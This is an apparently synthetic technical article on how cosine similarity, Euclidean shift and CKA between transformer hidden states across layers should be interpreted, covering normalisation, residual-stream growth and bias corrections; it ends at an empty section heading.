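# What the geometry of hidden states across layers says about computation in transformers

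## Hidden states, layers and normalisation in a transformer

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It turns a text into vectors, one for each word or piece of a word, and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which changes them. A hidden state is the vector for one of these words or pieces after a given layer. All hidden states in a model have the same number of coordinates, so anyone with access to the model can measure the angle or distance between the states after layers 10 and 11, for example, without labels or further training.

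Researchers often average the similarity between hidden states over many inputs, plot it against depth, and look for blocks of layers with similar states, a sharp drop in similarity, or a flat stretch where the state barely changes direction. They conclude from the blocks that the model works in phases, and from the flat stretch that some layers do little.

Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, ran 150 short prompts through three small models (GPT-2 Small, TinyLlama and Qwen2.5-1.5B). They computed the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle) between the hidden states of adjacent layers. They saw a "universal three-phase computational structure" of encoding, elaboration and output preparation in the resulting curves. The pattern disappeared when they shuffled the layers or gave the network random weights. These controls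 are good evidence that the pattern depends on training and layer order, but they aren't evidence that the middle layers elaborate anything, since a network could change the direction of its hidden states at the same depths while doing other work.

In *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs*, Shao, Wang and Fang (2026) compared hidden states at each layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct, both for the same question in two languages and for different questions in one language. Similarity across languages rose to a plateau in the middle layers and fell near the end, while similarity across questions fell and then rose. They inferred a stage that turns language into concepts, a stage that reasons and a stage that turns the result back into text. Within the reasoning stage, they classed layers as "idle" where the cosine between the states of neighbouring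 layers exceeded 0.95 (an angle below about 18 degrees), as it did in layers 23 to 28 of one model. They chose which stage to fine-tune with a separate intervention that tested sensitivity to storing numbers at lower precision, but they based the "idle" label on the cosine alone.

Whether inferences like these hold depends on how hidden states come about, and on what one means by the work of a layer.

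### The layer as an addition

Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network looks up a learned vector for each token, called its embedding. We write $h_0$ for this vector, $h_l$ for the token's hidden state after layer $l$, and $h_L$ for its hidden state after the last layer. In GPT-2 Small, these vectors each have 768 coordinates.

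A layer consists of two sublayers, attention and a feed-forward network, or MLP. Attention moves information between tokens. It multiplies each token's vector by learned matrices to form a query, a key and a value. For each token, it takes the dot product of the token's query with the keys of the tokens available to it, turns these scores into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, write this as $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^\top/\sqrt{d})\,V$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates. Several such operations, called heads, run in parallel. In a model that generates text, only the token itself and earlier tokens are available. The MLP processes each token separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function and multiplies the result by a second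 matrix.

Neither sublayer replaces the hidden state. Each adds its output to it. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, give the equations for Pre-LN, the design that most current language models use. With the numbering above they become

$$a_l = \mathrm{Attention}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_{l-1}))$$

$$m_l = \mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_{l-1} + a_l))$$

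$$h_l = h_{l-1} + a_l + m_l$$

Layer $l$ adds the update $u_l = a_l + m_l = h_l - h_{l-1}$ to the hidden state. The last state is therefore the sum $h_L = h_0 + u_1 + \dots + u_L$. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described transformers in terms of this running sum, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to.

The flat stretches need cautious interpretation because some resemblance between neighbouring states comes from the architecture, whatever the layers compute. The state after layer 20 is a sum of 21 terms, and the state after layer 21 is the same sum plus one more term.

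### What normalisation removes

Norm in the equations stands for one of two operations. For a vector $x$ with $d$ coordinates, mean $\mu = \frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2}$,

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x)_i = g_i\,\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sigma} + b_i$$

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)_i = g_i\,\frac{x_i}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_i x_i^2}$$

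The network learns the gains $g_i$ and the biases $b_i$. *Layer Normalization* (2016) introduced LayerNorm, which takes its mean and spread from the coordinates of a single input, whereas the earlier batch normalisation took them across many inputs. In *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, Zhang and Sennrich (2019) dropped the subtraction of the mean and found comparable performance with running times 7% to 64% shorter. Their method, RMSNorm, has since become the usual choice.

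A vector with two coordinates shows how LayerNorm and RMSNorm differ. With gains of 1 and no bias, LayerNorm turns (1, 3) into (−1, 1), and RMSNorm turns it into about (0.45, 1.34). Multiplying the vector by ten changes neither result. Adding 10 to both coordinates gives (11, 13), for which LayerNorm still returns (−1, 1), but RMSNorm returns about (0.91, 1.08), which points in a quite different direction. The two operations agree when the mean is zero.

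So a Pre-LN layer never receives the length of a hidden state. Two states that point the same way but differ tenfold in length give the next layer identical input (apart from the effect of a tiny constant added to avoid dividing by zero). This is the best argument for measuring angles, but length still matters because the layer adds its output to the unnormalised state, and the same update turns a long state less than a short one. The gains also stretch some coordinates more than others unless they are all equal, so the angle between two raw states is not the angle between the vectors that a layer works on.

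### Where the normalisation sits

Designs differ in what they normalise. The table gives the rule for one sublayer $F$ with input state $h$ and output state $h'$.

| Design | Rule | Difference $h' - h$ |
|---|---|---|
| Post-LN | $h' = \mathrm{Norm}(h + F(h))$ | sublayer output mixed with the effect of rescaling |
| Pre-LN | $h' = h + F(\mathrm{Norm}(h))$ | sublayer output |
| Sandwich-LN or Peri-LN | $h' = h + \mathrm{Norm}(F(\mathrm{Norm}(h)))$ | sublayer output at a standard size |

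The original transformer and BERT, a 2018 language model, used Post-LN, which makes training sensitive to the learning rate in the early steps. On a German–English translation task, Xiong and colleagues trained a Post-LN model at the full learning rate from the start and got a BLEU score (a measure of translation quality) of 8.45. When they raised the rate gradually, the score was about 34. Pre-LN models reached comparable results without the gradual start, but they need an extra normalisation after the last layer because nothing else rescales the stream before the prediction.

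In Pre-LN, however, nothing limits the size of an update. When Ding, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *CogView*, tried to train an ordinary Pre-LN model with 4 billion parameters to generate images from text, the arithmetic overflowed within 1,000 steps. Their remedy, Sandwich-LN, adds a second LayerNorm at the end of each sublayer, before the addition. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Peri-LN*, studied essentially the same arrangement under the name Peri-LN and identified it in the open models Gemma 2 and OLMo 2. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) also identifies it in Gemma 3. In the models that Kim and colleagues trained, the variance of the hidden states stayed roughly constant through the layers under Post-LN, grew exponentially with depth under Pre-LN and grew about linearly under Peri-LN.

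The distance between neighbouring states therefore means different things in different models. In a Pre-LN model it is the length of the update, but in a Post-LN model it may not be. For example, if the normalisation is RMSNorm with gains of 1 and a sublayer's output points in exactly the same direction as the state it is added to, the rescaling cancels the addition and the state does not change, however long the output is.

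In some recent designs, the hidden state can be defined in more than one way. *DepthBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten architectures, including hyper-connections (HC), which keeps several residual streams in parallel, and AttnRes, which gives each layer a weighted mixture of all earlier outputs. Large models such as DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 use related designs. To compute angles, Wang and colleagues concatenated HC's four streams and used the mixture for AttnRes. Other choices would have been defensible and might have given different results.

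### Reading a prediction from a hidden state

After the last layer a Pre-LN model normalises the state once more and multiplies it by the unembedding $W_U$, a matrix that yields one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies this readout too early, to the state after layer $l$:

$$p^{(l)} = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_l))$$

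In a Pre-LN model, applying the final readout to the hidden state at layer $l$ amounts to skipping every later layer. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of a chess-playing network, points out that this is straightforward because normalisation never acts on the residual stream itself. In a Post-LN model, an intermediate state has yet to pass through a series of normalisations, so the final readout does not fit it in the same way.

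Unlike a plain angle between hidden states, the lens relates a state to the output. Two states can lie far apart in directions that the unembedding barely uses and still yield the same prediction. Csordás and colleagues applied the lens to Llama 3.1 70B and found that the intermediate predictions began to approach the final one around the middle of the network, as measured by KL divergence (how far one probability distribution is from another). The lens's failures are hard to interpret. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that it does not produce plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and that even where it seems to work, layers may represent the same feature differently. A nonsensical readout at layer 10 may mean that the state contains no prediction yet, or that it contains one in a form that $W_U$ does not decode correctly.

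### Three senses of a layer's function

We can describe what a layer does by its effect on the network's output. To measure this effect, we skip the layer, passing its input unchanged to the rest of the network, and record how the predicted probabilities or the loss change.

It can also be a question about the rest of the network. Csordás and colleagues skip layer $s$ and compare the update $\bar{u}_l$ that a later layer $l$ then makes with its usual update:

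$$C(s,l) = \frac{\lVert u_l - \bar{u}_l \rVert}{\lVert u_l \rVert}$$

A value of 0 means layer $l$ adds exactly what it added before, and a value of 1 means the change is as large as the update.

The question can also be about the mapping that a layer computes, the rule that assigns an update to every possible input. Two layers compute the same mapping if they would make the same update for every input, wherever they are in the stack. Wang and colleagues swap two layers and record the relative change in the loss. This gives some evidence of whether the mappings match, although swapping two layers whose updates are both negligible would also leave the loss nearly unchanged.

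A made-up network shows how much these senses can differ. It has no normalisation, and its state has a coordinate A, which the unembedding uses as the score for "Paris", and a coordinate B, which it does not use. Both start at zero. Layer 1 adds 1 to B, layer 2 adds 5 to A, layer 3 adds 2B to A, and layer 4 subtracts 2B from A, so the final score is 5. Skipping layer 2 lowers the score to 0, although layers 3 and 4 make the same updates as before. Skipping layer 1 reduces the updates of layers 3 and 4 to zero, but the score is still 5 because those updates had cancelled each other. Layer 2 might add 5 on every input or only when the text mentions France, and these two mappings would produce identical hidden states on prompts about France.

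Trained networks show the same separation in a milder form. In Llama 3.1 70B, on ten grade-school mathematics problems, Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the second half had little influence on the updates of later layers. It affected the prediction of the current token about as much as skipping an earlier layer did, but mattered much less for tokens further along in the text. A layer's effect on the output therefore depends on which token's output is measured. The updates of these layers were also short relative to the residual stream, except in the last few. Judging importance by that length would have correctly predicted their small influence on later updates but underestimated their effect on the current prediction.

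In the 32-layer models in *DepthBench*, by contrast, about 7% of pairs of layers in the last three quarters of the network had a score $C$ above 0.45 under HC, against about 1% under Pre-LN. But when Wang and colleagues removed single layers and tested the models on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the results were similar for both designs. Performance fell sharply without the first layer and modestly without most later layers.

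Angles and distances describe the hidden states produced on some set of inputs, and the question is which of these measurements bear on which of these three senses. The length of an update is presumably linked to the output, since skipping a layer removes exactly that vector from the stream, but the strength of the link depends on how sensitive the later layers and the unembedding are to it. The similarity of two layers' states has no such direct link to the similarity of their mappings, because a hidden state is the output of one mapping and the input to the next, and two quite different mappings can take nearly the same vector as input.

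## What cosine similarity, Euclidean shift and CKA measure

Measures of similarity between hidden states can lead to opposite conclusions about the same layer, because they are insensitive to different kinds of change. Cosine similarity and Euclidean shift compare two states of the same token. CKA (centred kernel alignment) compares two layers using their states for a whole set of inputs.

### Measures for a single token

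For two hidden states of the same token, $h_l$ and $h_m$, cosine similarity is their dot product divided by their lengths:

$$\cos(h_l,h_m)=\frac{h_l\cdot h_m}{\lVert h_l\rVert\,\lVert h_m\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two hidden states $h_l$ and $h_m$ is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Angular distance, $\arccos(\cos(h_l,h_m))/\pi$, turns these values into 0, 0.5 and 1. It holds the same information but makes small differences in direction easier to see. For example, cosines of 0.98 and 0.995 correspond to angles of 11.5 and 5.7 degrees, or angular distances of 0.064 and 0.032.

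The Euclidean shift is $\lVert h_m-h_l\rVert$, which between adjacent layers is the length of the update, $\lVert u_l\rVert$. The relative update size compares that length with the state the layer started from:

$$r_l=\frac{\lVert u_l\rVert}{\lVert h_{l-1}\rVert}$$

If a layer changes the state from (3, 4) to (6, 8), the Euclidean shift is 5 and the relative update size is 1, but the cosine between the layer's input and output is 1. A layer can therefore change the state even when the cosine is 1.

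### CKA as a cosine between tables

To compute CKA, we run $n$ inputs through the network, write one layer's states as the rows of a matrix $X$ and the other layer's states as the rows of $Y$, and subtract from each column its mean. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, give the linear version, which most later work uses:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

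Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator equals $\sum_{i,j}(x_i\cdot x_j)(y_i\cdot y_j)$, where $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the two layers' centred states for input $i$. Each layer has a table of dot products between the states for every pair of inputs, and CKA is the cosine between the two tables when each is flattened into a vector. CKA is high when inputs that lie close together in one layer also lie close together in the other.

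| Measure | Changes that leave it the same |
|---|---|
| Cosine similarity, angular distance | rescaling either state; rotating both states in the same way |
| Euclidean shift | adding one vector to both states; rotating both in the same way |
| Relative update size | rescaling both states by one factor; rotating both in the same way |
| Linear CKA | rotating, reflecting or uniformly rescaling all of a layer's states, or adding one vector to all of them, even if the other layer stays as it is |

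Kornblith and colleagues wanted a measure that is unchanged by rotations because they were comparing separately trained networks. Two such networks may learn the same features in a different order, and reordering coordinates is an orthogonal map (a rotation or reflection). Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older measure, is unchanged by every invertible linear map. Kornblith and colleagues did not want this property, and they proved that a measure with it can't tell layers apart once they are at least as wide as the number of examples, provided the states are linearly independent. With 150 prompts and the 768 coordinates of GPT-2 Small, CCA therefore couldn't tell the layers apart.

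Suppose a layer groups the coordinates in pairs and turns each pair $(x,y)$ into $(-y,x)$. This rotates every state by 90 degrees, so the cosine between input and output is 0, the angular distance is 0.5, and the Euclidean shift is 1.41 times the length of the state. But the dot product between any two states stays the same, so CKA is 1.

Both results are correct. The rotation preserves every distinction between inputs, and a later layer with suitably rotated weights could use those distinctions. But the unembedding's weights are fixed, so it would compute its scores from the wrong coordinates. Ignoring rotations is much harder to justify when comparing layers of one transformer, which all read from and add to the same coordinates, than when comparing two networks.

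CKA can also fall when cosine similarity stays at 1. Take four inputs with states (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and a layer that triples the first two and leaves the others alone. Every cosine is 1 because no state changes direction. CKA falls to 0.78 because the states no longer lie at equal distances from the centre. In a Pre-LN model with RMSNorm, normalisation would remove this change before the next sublayer, so in this respect cosine reflects that sublayer's input better than CKA does.

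### How the size and direction of an update determine the cosine

The measures for a single token are linked by an identity. Let a layer add the update $u$ to the state $h$, let $r=\lVert u\rVert/\lVert h\rVert$, and let $c$ be the cosine between $u$ and $h$. The dot product of input and output is

$$h\cdot(h+u)=\lVert h\rVert^2+h\cdot u=\lVert h\rVert^2(1+rc)$$

and the squared length of the output is

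$$\lVert h+u\rVert^2=\lVert h\rVert^2(1+2rc+r^2)$$

Dividing the dot product by the two lengths gives

$$\cos(h,h+u)=\frac{1+rc}{\sqrt{1+2rc+r^2}}$$

An update at right angles to the state ($c=0$) and a fifth as long ($r=0.2$) gives a cosine of $1/\sqrt{1.04}$, or 0.981, and one a tenth as long gives 0.995. For small updates the formula is close to $1-r^2(1-c^2)/2$, so halving the update's length cuts the gap between the cosine and 1 to about a quarter. Curves of adjacent-layer cosine therefore stay close to 1, which makes moderate updates look negligible.

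The factor $1-c^2$ appears because only the part of the update perpendicular to the state turns it. An update parallel to the state changes only its length. The cosine between neighbouring states depends on both $r$ and $c$, so neither can be recovered from it without knowing the other. For the 90-degree rotation, $r=\sqrt2$ and $c=-1/\sqrt2$, which makes the numerator zero.

Shao and colleagues called a layer idle when the cosine was above 0.95. If the update is at right angles to the state, that threshold corresponds to $r=0.33$, so a layer could add a vector nearly a third as long as the state and still count as idle. A parallel update could double the state and the layer would still count as idle.

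### A baseline without learning

A cosine that rises with depth seems to show that later layers do less. But it also rises in a network that has learned nothing. Suppose the state starts at zero and layer $l$ adds either 1 or −1 to coordinate $l$, according to a coin toss for each input. Every update has length 1 and is orthogonal to all earlier ones. After $l$ layers the squared length of the state is $l$. The state after a later layer $m$ contains the same $l$ updates plus $m-l$ others, so the dot product of the two states is also $l$, and

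$$\cos(h_l,h_m)=\frac{l}{\sqrt{l}\,\sqrt{m}}=\sqrt{\frac{l}{m}}$$

The cosine is 0.71 for layers 1 and 2, 0.98 for layers 30 and 31, and 0.5 for layers 10 and 40. For every eighth layer of a 40-layer network, the layer similarity matrix is:

| Layer | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **8** | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| **16** | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| **24** | 0.58 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
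| **32** | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| **40** | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Each Euclidean step is 1, and each layer contributes equally to the result. Removing any single layer's update from the final state leaves a vector whose cosine with the original is $\sqrt{39/40}$, about 0.99, whether the layer was the first or the thirty-first. But someone who saw only the matrix might well infer that early layers transform the state rapidly and later layers merely refine it. By the 0.95 criterion, every layer from the eleventh on would be idle. The relative update size also falls with depth, because it divides a constant update by a growing state. Of the measures for a single token, only the unscaled shift is the same for every layer.

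The baseline cosine depends on the initial embedding and on how fast the state grows. An embedding of length 3, orthogonal to all the updates, raises the cosine for layers 1 and 2 from 0.71 to 0.95, because both states then contain the same large component. If the squared length of the state grows exponentially with depth, as Kim and colleagues found for the variance in their Pre-LN models, orthogonal updates give the same cosine at every depth. So the baseline needs to use the lengths measured in the model under study.

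CKA gives the same matrix as cosine here, provided there are enough inputs. Each layer adds a feature uncorrelated with the earlier ones, so layer $l$'s centred table is a sum of $l$ components of equal size, and layer $m$'s is a sum of those $l$ and $m - l$ more of the same size. The cosine between the two tables is therefore $\sqrt{l/m}$ again. Agreement between the measures is thus weak evidence of learned structure.

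In *Tracing Representation Progression*, Jiang, Zhou and Zhu (2024) trained the image classifier DeiT-S and compared each layer with the final one. Cosine similarity and CKA rose in a similar way towards the final layer, and they concluded that residual connections leave little rotation between layers. This is plausible, and the coin-toss network doesn't rotate its states either. But they explain the steady rise with a theorem that assumes training has brought the network onto a geodesic, a shortest path between distributions of states. The rise alone is weak evidence for that assumption, because adding orthogonal vectors is enough to produce such a rise.

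### Choices that change the result

Two studies can both report the cosine similarity between layers 10 and 11 but calculate it differently. One may average the cosines of many tokens, while the other may take the cosine of the average states. Suppose two tokens have the states (1, 3) and (1, −3), and the next layer turns them into (1, −3) and (1, 3). The cosine is −0.8 for each token, so the average of the cosines is −0.8. The average state is (1, 0) at both layers, so the cosine of the averages is 1. The results differ because averaging the states first removes the differences between tokens.

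Averaging over a text's tokens can also hide what a layer does, because changing only a few tokens hardly affects the mean. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) used this mean for language models, whereas Jiang and colleagues used the one token from which a model makes its prediction. The last token's state is the natural choice for questions about a model's next-word prediction, while the mean suits questions about the text as a whole.

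Shao and colleagues compared the states of different questions at the same layer. The cosines between these states measure how well the layer separates its inputs, while the cosine between one token's states at two layers measures how far the state has turned. The 90-degree rotation reduces the cosine for the same token to 0 but doesn't change any of the cosines between inputs.

Cosine similarity also depends on whether the hidden states are centred. Jiang and colleagues subtracted the mean over all samples before computing cosines, but many others don't. Without this step, a vector that all states share can dominate the cosine. Such a vector contributes nothing to CKA, which always includes centring.

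Using CKA also requires deciding what counts as an input. Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, stacked the vectors of all valid tokens from all texts, with one row per token. This gives many more rows than using one vector per text, but tokens from the same text resemble one another, so there are fewer independent observations than rows.

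Equal values of cosine and CKA needn't mean equal similarity. *When Does Depth Help?* (Gong, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a study of a transformer for tabular data, plots both in one matrix, with CKA above the diagonal and cosine below it. A construction from Gröger and colleagues shows why the two halves need separate scales. They mix a random signal common to two representations with independent noise, so that the cosine between paired states is about $\rho$ when there are many coordinates. The true CKA is then $\rho^2$, so a cosine of 0.5 corresponds to a CKA of 0.25, though the two were equal in the coin-toss network.

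### Why CKA is too high when inputs are few

With few inputs, CKA gives high scores even to unrelated data. Suppose $X$ and $Y$ contain independent random states with $d$ coordinates of variance 1. The numerator of CKA sums $(x_i\cdot x_j)(y_i\cdot y_j)$ over all pairs of inputs, including each input paired with itself. Each of the $n$ self-pairs contributes the product of two squared lengths, about $d^2$. The other terms are as often negative as positive and roughly cancel, leaving a total of about $nd^2$.

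In the denominator, nothing cancels. Each layer's table has the same self-pairs, which contribute $nd^2$ to the sum of squares, and about $n^2$ other entries whose squares average $d$. Ignoring small corrections, unrelated data therefore score

$$\frac{nd^2}{nd^2+n^2d}=\frac{d}{d+n}$$

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe quote an approximation for CKA in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024). When both representations have width $d$, it becomes $d/(d+n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of inputs. For a width of 768, it gives a CKA of 0.84 with 150 inputs, 0.43 with 1,000 and 0.008 with 100,000.

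The states of a trained model don't vary equally in all directions. If $\lambda_1,\lambda_2,\dots$ are the variances along their principal directions, the calculation above holds with $d$ replaced by the participation ratio $\gamma=(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2/\sum_i\lambda_i^2$, an effective number of dimensions. With $\gamma=50$ and 150 inputs, the chance level is 0.25 rather than 0.84. Because $\gamma$ can differ between layers of the same width, so can the bias. Gong and colleagues found that the number of directions needed to explain 90% of the variance rose in the early layers of their model and fell near the output. In such a model, part of any pattern in uncorrected CKA across depth could come from the bias.

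The problem also occurs when the representations share a real signal. Gröger and colleagues proved that, in the construction with a shared signal, CKA tends to 1 as the width grows and the number of inputs stays fixed, whatever the true value $\rho^2$.

The usual correction leaves the self-pairs out. Let $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ be the two layers' tables of dot products before centring, with zeros on the diagonal, and let $\mathbf 1$ be a column of ones. An unbiased estimate of the numerator (up to a constant) is

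$$S(K,L)=\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L)+\frac{(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde L\mathbf 1)}{(n-1)(n-2)}-\frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\tilde L\mathbf 1\right]$$

The trace sums the products over all pairs of different inputs, and the other two terms account for centring. Debiased CKA is $S(K,L)/\sqrt{S(K,K)\,S(L,L)}$. Unlike ordinary CKA, it can be negative.

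Murphy and colleagues compared ordinary and debiased CKA on random matrices with 1,024 rows and between 10 and 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA rose with the number of columns, while debiased CKA stayed near zero. They then compared layers of an image classifier with brain scans of people who had viewed the same images. Ordinary CKA was only slightly higher when each image was matched with the right scan than when the scans were shuffled. Debiased CKA was near zero for shuffled scans, and small and positive for correctly matched scans in several visual areas.

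The correction takes so little compute that it is worth using even when the sample looks large. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) compares layers of 1,024 and 2,048 dimensions on 25,000 samples. At these sizes, ordinary CKA would still be about 0.04 to 0.08 for evenly spread random data. The paper reports a debiased CKA of at most 0.00054 with shuffled pairs.

Debiased CKA still has some bias, because a ratio of unbiased estimates is not itself unbiased. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that CKA has no unbiased estimator. When data are limited, they recommend considering the squared distance between the two centred tables, which does have one. But this distance lacks CKA's normalisation. Doubling all of a layer's states quadruples the entries of its table, so the distance between transformer layers would partly reflect the growth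 of the residual stream.

Observing only a sample of the coordinates causes a different error. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) shows that it makes the usual debiased CKA too low. If both representations have a participation ratio of $\gamma$ and we observe $Q$ coordinates of each, the expected score is roughly the true CKA divided by $1+(\gamma-1)/Q$. With $\gamma$ and $Q$ both equal to 100, the score is about half the true value. This matters greatly for brain recordings, which capture a small fraction of the neurons. Researchers can read every coordinate of a transformer, so the error matters less there unless they keep a random subset to save memory or treat the model's units as a sample from a larger population.

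### Calibration against chance

Gröger and colleagues avoid deriving a separate correction for each measure. They shuffle the rows of one matrix, so that its states no longer belong to the same inputs as the other's, and recompute the similarity. They repeat this 200 times or more, add the original score to the list, and take the value at the 95th percentile as a threshold $\tau$. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

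$$s_{\mathrm{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

A raw CKA of 0.90 sounds high, but if shuffled data reach a threshold of 0.84 the calibrated score is 0.375.

Searching for the best match also inflates the score. Two models with 128 layers each have 16,384 pairs of layers, and the highest score among that many pairs will be high by chance alone. This can be corrected by applying the same shuffle to all layers, recording the highest score, repeating this with new shuffles, and setting the threshold from those maxima. Calibrating each pair separately and then picking the largest score does not remove the inflation.

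A prominent earlier finding was that the similarity between vision models and language models increases as the language models improve. Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison for 204 pairs of models on 1,024 images with captions. The correction lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for mutual nearest neighbours, the average share of an input's $k$ nearest neighbours that two representations have in common. The chance level of this measure is $k/(n-1)$, about 0.01 for ten neighbours, and doesn't depend on the width.

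They concluded that models converge in local neighbourhoods but not in global structure. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) objected that the two measures differ in more than scale, since the neighbour measure depends only on which inputs are close, whereas CKA also depends on how close they are. They added a global measure that ignores distances, the overlap between the two models' minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree connects all the inputs with the shortest total length of links. After the same calibration, this overlap also generally increased with capability. Requiring the lengths of the shared links to agree as well weakened the increase, as it did for nearest neighbours. Their objection seems right, and it applies to layers as much as to models. A low CKA between two layers may mean that distances have changed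 while most inputs have kept their neighbours.

Shuffling is less informative for layers of the same transformer, however, because it tests whether two sets of states are related at all, and each later state is a sum that includes the earlier one. In the coin-toss network, layers 30 and 31 would easily pass the test with a CKA of 0.98, even though the new coin toss is independent of the earlier ones. A baseline for this case has to keep the residual stream intact and remove only what the network has learned. Random weights do this, and orthogonal updates with the measured lengths would too.

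## How growing norms and normalisation distort distances

In the coin-toss network, every update had length 1, and the state grew only because the updates accumulated. Hidden states in trained Pre-LN models also grow, often faster, so a given angle or distance means different things at different layers. A shift of length 1 rotates the state, and so changes the next layer's input, far more at layer 5 than at layer 60, even though both shifts can add equally to the model's output.

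### Why the residual stream grows

Adding an update that is $r$ times as long as the state and has cosine $c$ with it multiplies the state's squared length by $1+2rc+r^2$. The state shrinks only if $c$ is below $-r/2$, so an update a fifth as long as the state shrinks it only if their cosine is below −0.1. An orthogonal update always lengthens it. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, argue that high-dimensional updates are unlikely to point against the state consistently enough to stop its growth. Early in training, a layer's output also tends to resemble its input, which makes $c$ positive and the growth faster.

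The norm's growth rate depends on the length of the updates. Before training, normalisation gives every layer an input of the same size, so all updates have about the same length. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) derives a variance that rises linearly with depth for untrained Pre-LN models, as in the coin-toss network. Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers* that a later layer must therefore produce an output about $\sqrt L$ long to overwrite the sum of $L$ updates of length 1.

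Training often makes hidden states grow more steeply across layers. In *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024) followed hidden states through the layers of 38 language models. With random weights, the steps between layers were about equally long. In most of the trained models, the length of the state grew roughly exponentially with depth. The steps also lined up slightly. To measure this, they rescaled every step to length 1 and divided the number of layers by the distance from start to end, which gives 1 for a straight path and $\sqrt L$ for $L$ orthogonal steps. The score averaged 6.54 before training, which is what orthogonal steps would give in a network of 43 layers, and 4.25 afterwards. In a network of that depth, an average cosine of only 0.03 between pairs of steps would account for the drop.

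Even if the hidden state's norm grows exponentially with depth, updates that grow in proportion to it can turn the state by the same angle at every layer. Late layers turn the state less when their updates are smaller relative to its norm, as Csordás and colleagues found in most of the second half of Llama 3.1 70B.

Updates may fall behind because a Pre-LN sublayer receives input of a standard size and can lengthen its output only through larger weights or gains. Csordás and colleagues point to weight decay, a training penalty that pulls weights towards zero. Franke and colleagues suspect that the learned gains do most of the amplifying because the penalty restrains the weights. Figliolia and Millidge add that a layer can match the length of the stream only on average, so a token with an unusually long state gets an update that is too short.

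### Long states and orthogonal updates

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in *Deja Vu* while trying to make language models faster. They wanted to predict ahead of time which attention heads and MLP neurons a token would need, which works only if the hidden state changes slowly from layer to layer. They ran seven sizes of OPT, a family of open models, on web text. In the largest, with 175 billion parameters, the cosine between neighbouring states was about 0.99 from the second layer on. For individual sublayers, the cosine between the input state and the output state was close to 1, and the cosine between the input state and the update was close to 0. Except in the first layer, the state was much longer than the update.

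Liu and colleagues attribute both cosines to this difference in length, but it explains only the first, between input and output. An orthogonal update with $r=0.14$ gives a cosine of 0.99 between them. The cosine between the state and the update doesn't depend on their lengths, and the number of dimensions is a more likely reason that it is near zero. States in the largest OPT model have 12,288 coordinates, and two random directions in such a space typically have a cosine within about 0.01 of zero. Since we would expect even unrelated vectors to be nearly orthogonal, near-orthogonality is weak evidence that a layer adds something new.

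Csordás and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 70B the cosine between update and state is near zero in the first layer, mostly positive for some layers after that, mostly negative through the rest of the first half, and positive from the middle on. They interpret negative values as erasing features and positive values as strengthening them. They caution that a model may store many features in overlapping directions, and that the cosine would not show a new feature written alongside a strengthened one. Whether or not their interpretation is right, the positive cosine in the second half means that part of each update only makes the state longer.

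### The curse of depth

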